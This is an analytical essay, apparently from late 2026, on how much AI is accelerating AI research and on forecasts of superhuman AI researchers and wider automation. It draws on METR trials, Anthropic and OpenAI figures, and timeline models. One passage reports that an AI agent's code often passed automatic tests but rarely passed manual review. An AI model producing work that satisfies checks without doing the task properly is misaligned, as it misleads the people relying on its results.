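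Answers to follow-up questions show where people doubted the argument. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating human experts on a set of day-long research tasks, partly because many already expected that by 2027. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people on month-long projects, the superforecasters moved close to the specialists, at 18% against 20.5%.

The specialists thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more skeptical, even then.

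## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Those forecasters answered in 2025, when there was little evidence. Since then, several groups have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and their figures range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Much of the spread arises because some figures are for single tasks, while others are for a researcher's whole output or the pace at which models improve.

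### Developers who felt faster than they were

Early in 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

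The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research today, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and already knew their code very well. Their misjudgment matters more, since many later figures rely on people's own impressions of how much AI helps them. METR (2025) also ran an AI agent on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so it would have needed a lot of cleanup.

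In February 2026, METR published early results from a larger follow-up. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

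A survey avoids that problem but relies on impressions again. METR (2026) asked people about speed, meaning how much less time their tasks take, and separately about value, meaning how much more useful work they get done. Respondents reported about three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. When AI makes minor tasks quick, people start doing ones that weren't worth the trouble before. A researcher who now makes ten charts in the time one used to take may not learn much more.

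### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested the AI instead of asking its users. They timed people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people a time $t$, the curve puts the model's chance of completing it at

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon at 50% success and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

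METR at first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. It revised the test early in 2026, removing flawed tasks and adding longer ones. After the revision, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Until then, developers can increase the computing they use for reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets grow.

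The test soon ran short of hard tasks. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is compatible with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold jump. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artifact.

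Doubling the length of task an AI can complete is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refits the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. In this fit, longer tasks are barely harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so this flat stretch makes progress before then look faster than it was and can't explain the faster growth since.

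### An acceleration that AI didn't cause

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares four measures of progress. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted these three best overall, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

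The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training models for these conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change of pace. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest because answers can be checked automatically.

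So progress probably did speed up, at least in those fields. But the change seems to have come from new training methods in 2024, when AI could do very little research by itself. The pace could double again for ordinary reasons like this, which would have to be ruled out before crediting a later doubling to AI.

### What the companies count

AI companies have published many figures on their own use of AI. The largest are for lines of code, which can increase without the software getting better. The eightfold rise in code per engineer that Kwa analyzed comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." By October 2026, Anthropic put code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, with Claude writing more than 90% of it, in a securities filing reported by Infobae.

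Anthropic's internal tests have similar problems. According to Tom's Hardware, the company regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a big improvement in skill, but Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code the company actually uses.

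A September estimate from Anthropic comes closer to what the forecasts need. Based on ratings by its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up sharply from less than 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work overall would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real speedup could be higher.

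OpenAI describes a similar shift in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its goal was an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, it reached that goal on time. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with figures like these, because research has many other bottlenecks.

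The agents' success rates vary by task. In OpenAI's November results, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Longer tasks need more supervision. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's earlier figures, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers also each ran a record number of experiments in August, but they had more computing power too, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from agents.

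### Choosing what to try

A laboratory short of chips gains more from better experiments than from more code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI can run such research in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so skill at coding doesn't decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

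This may be the most important result so far for the feedback loop, because it concerns computing power, the resource that is supposed to hold research back. If every experiment at a laboratory became 2.3 times as efficient, the laboratory would learn as much from its chips as it would have from 2.3 times as many before. It is far from certain that the gain would extend to every experiment, because eight tasks are a small sample and all of them come with a problem already chosen.

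In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the results, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

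These results are consistent with *TasteVal*. Models now seem very good at finding efficient ways to reach a stated goal, but much worse at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. A superhuman AI researcher would need both skills, but a laboratory with good human leaders could get a large speedup from the first alone.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version METR read gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as a threshold if AI plausibly caused it. METR published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic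 in October 2026* (2026), on November 5.

METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

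The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide. METR estimates a pace of about two and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

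The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't use. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's progress had been steady apart from a single jump at Mythos. That is harder to argue with the unreleased models included, the latest of which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An earlier post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large training run or from Anthropic's attention to its internal benchmarks. METR saw the company's data on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the acceleration. Tuning to the benchmarks is harder to rule out, and many of them are nearly saturated.

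METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life." Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

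Readers can't check the reasoning behind these judgments. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is believable, since a list of what works would be very useful to them.

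The 1.9 therefore deserves more trust than the 80%. It comes from scores that METR could at least describe, and outsiders can argue about the method. The 80% is an informed guess based largely on evidence that nobody else can examine. METR took no payment, and its staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they don't seem to have just confirmed their expectations. They still had some awkward incentives. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

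### What a doubled pace would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labor uplift that METR's figure implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because training compute grew no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labor uplift, so the uplift must be between $2^2$ and $3^2$, or roughly four to nine times.

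Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at an uplift of about tenfold, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the speedup they reported from the latest model reached twelvefold in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is less reassuring given that the developers who felt 20% faster were working 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) had itself criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

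### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues translated METR's figures into a pace of 1.7 attributable to AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to a baseline of 1 gives roughly the same figure. That pace put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a pace that high by November.

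They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive, using six methods.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff's reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research work keeps rising on trend | Late 2027 |
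| Uplift per index point | Each extra point of capability brings a larger gain than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A software explosion happens | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures must match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method extends the recent, faster rate of progress in a straight line and doesn't require AI to speed research up any further. Only one of its two dates allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The labor-uplift method gives the latest date. The forecasters who used it think that its assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the staff reports behind it may be too optimistic.

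The method based on automation levels extends Anthropic's own graph of how much work AI does. Like the previous two methods, it leaves out any further speedup from automation. The fourth method assumes that the factor by which uplift grows with each point on the capability index will keep rising, as it must recently have done. It gives a date of December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate. If AI did no meaningful research a year ago, all the speedup must have come since, and the date moves to July.

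Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year *if* software improvements can sustain an explosion. It can't also be evidence that they will.

The filtered model is the most elaborate. It starts with the AI Futures Model, the group's step-by-step version of the feedback loop, which simulates many futures with different inputs. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of these reach SAR by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the remaining futures the speedup had been growing faster than that.

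Relying on this filter is risky because an observation that the model gave less than a 4% chance is evidence against the model as well as evidence for its fastest runs. Lifland and colleagues tried to find what the model got wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

The agreement among the six methods is also less impressive than the table suggests, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company. If AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace turned out to be 1.3 instead of 1.7, the filtered model would lose its basis and the research-taste date would move later. The group's estimate of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also depends on skill at AI research carrying over quickly to everything else.

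### Could more chips explain it?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, some of the effect that METR attributes to AI came from the extra chips.

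Redwood Research's formula shows how much this could matter. Let $S$ be labor uplift and $K$ the experimental compute as a multiple of its usual trend. The overall pace is then about

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\,K^{0.45}S^{0.55}.$$

| Labor uplift | Pace with experimental compute on trend | Pace with twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 2.29 |
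| 7 | 2.28 | 2.99 |

These figures are somewhat too high because they leave out the faster exhaustion of easy ideas. Still, extra compute can't explain the whole speedup, since doubling the pace without AI's help would take nearly eight times the usual experimental compute. But a twofold uplift from AI combined with twice the usual compute gives a pace of 1.67 times the usual, which is inside METR's interval. In that case, AI would account for about half of the speedup rather than 80%.

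Tadepalli considers extra experimental compute extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. The reasoning is sound, though Anthropic would have to find more chips or take them from customers and training runs. The objection holds, and it weakens the 80% and every forecast that starts from 1.7, though it doesn't undermine the measured acceleration.

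### Could the researchers be wrong about themselves?

Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. He had earlier used a sevenfold uplift to account for most of METR's estimate. By the same formula, a laboratory with that much uplift would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than give up its AI, since $7^{-0.55/0.45}$ is about 0.09. It would also rather lose 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

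OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades for a November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI rather than GPT-5.2. The compute answer implies an uplift of $0.7^{-0.45/0.55}$, or about 1.3, and the headcount answer implies nearly the same. An uplift of 1.3 would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

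The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic's staff, because GPT-5.2 was already useful when it came out in December 2025. The 1.3 therefore measures roughly a year's improvement, not the whole benefit of having AI. A year's improvement is close to the right quantity for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025. But OpenAI is a different company, and the figure relies on guesses about how many colleagues one would trade for a better model. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

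He is probably right that seven, and especially twelve, is too high. People asked to estimate a multiple tend to remember the afternoon when AI did a week's work better than the days when it didn't help. This weakens Cotra's comparison with the Slack polls and the labor-uplift forecast for mid-2028. It weakens METR's estimate less, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But it leaves METR's conclusion without a convincing explanation of how AI produced so large an effect, at least in the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

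### Google DeepMind's return

Six months ago, Google DeepMind's public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and Gemini 4 Neon ranked third in November. Tadepalli asks how DeepMind could have caught up if the lab with the best internal AI makes the fastest progress. DeepMind's published results on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

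If Anthropic had been moving at twice DeepMind's pace, its lead should have grown by about six months of ordinary progress over those six months, but the public gap shrank. This is a good argument against the idea that the first company with a strong feedback loop has already locked in its lead. It is the weakest of the three arguments against the acceleration itself, because following a competitor is easier than going first, DeepMind may have sped up too, and release dates are a poor guide to the models that companies keep for themselves.

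### The data that would decide

The most useful missing number is Anthropic's experimental compute in each quarter since 2024. Anthropic could let an auditor publish it as a multiple of the earlier trend, which would give competitors little help. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. Direct estimates of algorithmic progress would be nearly as useful, but Anthropic redacted the ones METR has seen.

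An experiment could measure uplift without relying on researchers' own impressions. A laboratory could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and a six-month-old model to others, then have judges rate the results without knowing which model each team used. Researchers would probably accept an older model more readily than the developers in METR's study accepted having no model. Teams depend on each other's work, which would make the comparison less clear, but the result would still be better evidence than a poll.

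Measuring the pace again would also help, ideally at several companies and with tests that the models haven't saturated. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising through the first half of 2027 as the models improve, but it should level off or fall back if Anthropic mostly got a one-time gain from extra chips or new methods. The filtered model's median date for SAR is February 2027, so at least one of these forecasts will be tested within three months.

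## Does skill at AI research carry over to everything else?

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would be extremely good at one job, while TED-AI would have to be good at every desk job and HLMI at every kind of task. Forecasts that put these targets within months of each other assume that AI able to do AI research will soon become good at everything else.

### The case for a short step

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the usual argument that a company with SAR can use it to build better AI, and so quickly ends up with TED-AI. On this view, any remaining weakness, whether in drafting contracts or reading X-rays, is a problem in AI research, so the company can set its automated researchers to work out why the system fails, generate training material and try new methods until it succeeds.

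Some skills may also carry over without any extra work. Second Thoughts describes a discussion in which Eli Lifland argued that large coding projects teach a system to notice when it is on the wrong track and to know when to change its approach. Lawyers and managers need the same judgment. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research draws on so many abilities that AI able to do all of it would already be doing much of the economy's other work. They meant this as a reason to expect research to be automated late, but it would also shorten the step from automating research to automating everything else.

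In the AI Futures Model, the step from SAR to TED-AI is one more milestone in AI research, so evidence of faster research brings both dates forward. In April, for example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its median dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, mainly because of progress in coding. Its medians for TED-AI moved by about as much.

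Tadepalli objects that METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI research to everything else, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about it. He is right, and that step greatly affects the forecast. If someone gives SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, and SAR typically arrives in the middle of that year, they are assuming a two-thirds chance that TED-AI follows within about six months. Someone who accepts the 75% but puts the chance of TED-AI following that quickly at one in five should give TED-AI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

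### What a faster laboratory still has to wait for

The main objection to a short step from AI research to other skills is that most skills depend on experience a laboratory doesn't provide. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which began about twenty years ago. In 2024, Waymo rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars honked at each other constantly when they crowded in at night. Nobody on the team had foreseen this, and they discovered it only by running a large fleet in a real city. The *AI 2027* scenario leaves little time for such discoveries, or for biologists and executives to teach AI what they know. In a comment on the article, Oliver Sourbut adds that becoming superhuman in any field takes experiments in that field, just as AI research does.

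How much this delays things depends on how much experience a learner needs. People learn to drive in perhaps fifty hours and to practice medicine in several years, so the experience required can't be enormous. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do, copies of one system could work in thousands of hospitals at once and pool what they learned. The objection is strongest where results take years, as in corporate strategy and some clinical trials, because extra copies don't make the results arrive sooner.

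### Easy to check, hard to check

Developers can train AI by trial and error wherever a computer can grade the answer, so AI should acquire skills with checkable answers first. Theoretical physics fits this pattern well. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, with answers that nobody could guess or look up. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The graders had first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions.

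The set covers so many branches of physics that probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. But most of the problems involve applying known techniques to a new case. One requires adapting a published calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, from five dimensions to four.

AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, but they have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because physicists can calculate only after they have constructed a theory, decided what is worth asking about it and turned the question into something calculable. In the researchers' experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at switching from a problem that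 turns out to be too hard to an easier one that is still worth solving. The researchers can't quantify either weakness, and they acknowledge that other physicists may have had different experiences.

A famous conjecture in mathematics is a question that someone has already chosen, and a computer can check the proof. The contrast between mathematics and physics is therefore what we would expect if AI were much better at answering questions than at choosing them. But the contrast could also arise because physics has fewer famous problems that calculation alone could settle. SAR would by definition be good at choosing questions about AI, but nobody yet knows whether that skill would help it choose questions in physics.

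### Forecasting

Forecasting world events looks like a harder test of carry-over, because it means weighing incomplete evidence about politics, business and war. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. No AI had won it before. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August he thought they were close. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

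Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the 2026 results.

AI has also done well at forecasting company earnings. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) found that a system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a score at least that high would come up about once in 80,000 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since the same economic surprise can affect many companies in one quarter, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

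These results are good evidence that progress in AI reaches well beyond programming. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general-purpose models are only about six months behind systems built specially for forecasting, so much of the skill seems to come with general improvement. But forecasting is easier to train than, say, running a school, because ordinary forecasting questions eventually have definite answers and developers can train models on thousands of old ones.

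Even within forecasting, skill at one kind of question does not fully carry over to others. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander consulted think AI is still worse at these than top superforecasters, but expect it to improve gradually. Questions about cause and effect are even harder to grade, because nobody can rerun an election. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

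### Consistency and sight

Someone who wants to hand a whole job to AI needs it to get the simple parts right nearly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows some coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in the foreground without steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and then wrote close variants of it.

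The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the same question.

Small error rates matter a lot in long jobs. If each step goes right 97% of the time and one uncorrected error ruins the result, a job of 20 steps succeeds 54% of the time and a job of 100 steps only 5%. Real work is usually more forgiving, because agents can check their work and people make mistakes too. The exam also selects for questions that some model had answered incorrectly, so its error rates are higher than on everyday questions of similar difficulty.

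Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Other tests show the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions covering 21 visual abilities, and 16% of the questions defeated all eight models in all three runs. Among counting questions, that share was 62%. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the comparison later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, but the best score by any model was still 45% for recognizing text content and 50% for visual reasoning.

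The gap was even larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), whose tasks include counting the separate regions of an image and the shapes that appear only once. Three people averaged 96%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which was much stronger at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Neither test shows that vision improves automatically with programming ability.

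Models have improved much more at everyday reasoning in text. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and common-sense problems. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the test's makers have since struck out their statement that people outperform every model.

Answers about images are often easy to check, because a computer can generate any number of test images, such as pictures with a known number of circles. Automated researchers should therefore be able to fix models' poor vision quickly, as long as a company thinks it worth the computing power. Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 3% to 96% in eighteen months, so it would be unwise to treat today's visual scores as a lasting limit. Kelly and colleagues report that letting a model reason for longer helps much less with images than with text, which suggests that the fix will have to come from training.

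### Physical work

Robotics is a bigger obstacle to HLMI, because robots have to learn by handling real objects. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its first general model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot activity, or 14 months of continuous work. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion fragments of text, which would take about 48,000 years to read at ten fragments a second. There is far less robot data than text, though an hour of robot data may teach a model more or less than an hour of reading.

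Skill has nonetheless begun to carry over from one place to another. In April 2025, the company's next model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. It had learned partly from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, along with images and text from the web. After training in that many homes, it did about as well in a new home as a version that had practiced there. It still made mistakes, and the chores were simple. Later that year, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that human operators could steer remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Robots can now do at least this much, but rewiring a house is much harder.

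More robots could supply the missing data. A fleet of 100,000 working 20 hours a day would record 48,000 years of activity in about seven months. Somebody would first have to build the robots and find places for them to practice, then repair whatever they broke. Simulation reduces the need for real trials, and automated researchers could improve it, but soft, wet or tangled materials are hard to simulate accurately.

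Replacing manual workers would take longer than building one robot that could do their jobs. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. If installations doubled every year, the total would pass a billion after about eleven years. Even in *AI 2027*, which has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, the robot economy doesn't fill its special economic zones until early 2030.

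### Two arguments for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known argument for a slow transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. In one of their examples, factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until owners had redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them.

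Plenty of evidence shows that AI capability and adoption can advance at different rates. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, summarizes a Knowable Magazine article on how AI had transformed radiologists' work without replacing them. It also cites an Ars Technica report on Meta's abandoned plan to reorganize around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%. But slow adoption doesn't delay HLMI or full automation of labor as the surveys define them, because both definitions depend only on what machines could do.

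Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often becomes reliable at important work by doing it, on a small scale at first and under supervision. If so, slow adoption also slows gains in capability, as it did with self-driving cars. A company could avoid this delay for work it does itself, but probably not for surgery.

They also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. This summer's tie between professionals and bots is still consistent with that, and an individual contest doesn't contradict a claim about teams. But the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, so the prediction now looks fragile.

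In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. They accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The *AI 2027* group accepted that AI might keep failing at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether such a system is close and less about its effects on the world.

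Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) is more directly about capability. His median forecast for the full automation of remote work, a target close to TED-AI, was around 2045. He doubted that software could improve explosively without more computing power for experiments. He also distrusted forecasts that list the remaining obstacles and estimate how long each will take to overcome, because AI has repeatedly turned out to lack abilities that nobody had thought to list. On this view, more obstacles will appear when AI starts doing whole jobs.

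Evidence from the past eighteen months has weakened Erdil's case but not refuted it. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than a cautious reading of economic trends would have suggested, and METR's findings at Anthropic make it harder to argue that automated research is a long way off. But a person could accept an SAR in 2028 and still expect the unlisted obstacles to take a decade. Erdil also co-founded Mechanize, which builds training tasks meant to help AI take over jobs. This is consistent with his view that each kind of work will need its own data.

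Some people who once stressed these gaps now expect them to close sooner. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel guessed that AI able to learn on the job would arrive in 2032. According to Mowshowitz, he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Which target needs what

The four targets require very different things, even if the same automated researchers work toward all of them.

| Target | Judgment that is hard to check | Reliable perception | Physical work | Cheaper than people |
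|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | In AI research | Little | None | Cheap enough to run at one company |
| TED-AI | In all desk work | For all desk work | None | Not required |
| HLMI | In every task | For every task | All of it | Yes |
| Full automation of labor | In every occupation | For every occupation | All of it | Yes |

SAR could arrive while AI still miscounts coffee mugs in images, because AI researchers rarely need that skill. TED-AI would require it, since some desk jobs consist largely of looking at images. The definitions in the last two rows are nearly the same, so HLMI and full automation should arrive close together, although the surveys put them further apart.

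The longest delay probably comes between TED-AI and HLMI. Suppose that SAR arrives at the end of 2027, and that the missing physical skills then need two years of laboratory work at today's pace, followed by five years of building and testing robots. With no acceleration, HLMI would arrive at the end of 2034. If AI made the laboratory work 25 times faster, HLMI would arrive in early 2033, less than two years sooner. Halving the time spent on robots would save two and a half years, so once research is automated, factories and test sites may affect the date more than further speeding up research.

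## How predictions made before 2020 turned out

Around 1960, several founders of AI research already assumed that skill at one kind of work would soon carry over to the rest, and some of them expected human-level machines within a few decades. Some of these early predictions are now misquoted, and some were wrong for reasons that no longer apply, though people often cite them as a reason to dismiss current forecasts.

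### What the pioneers said

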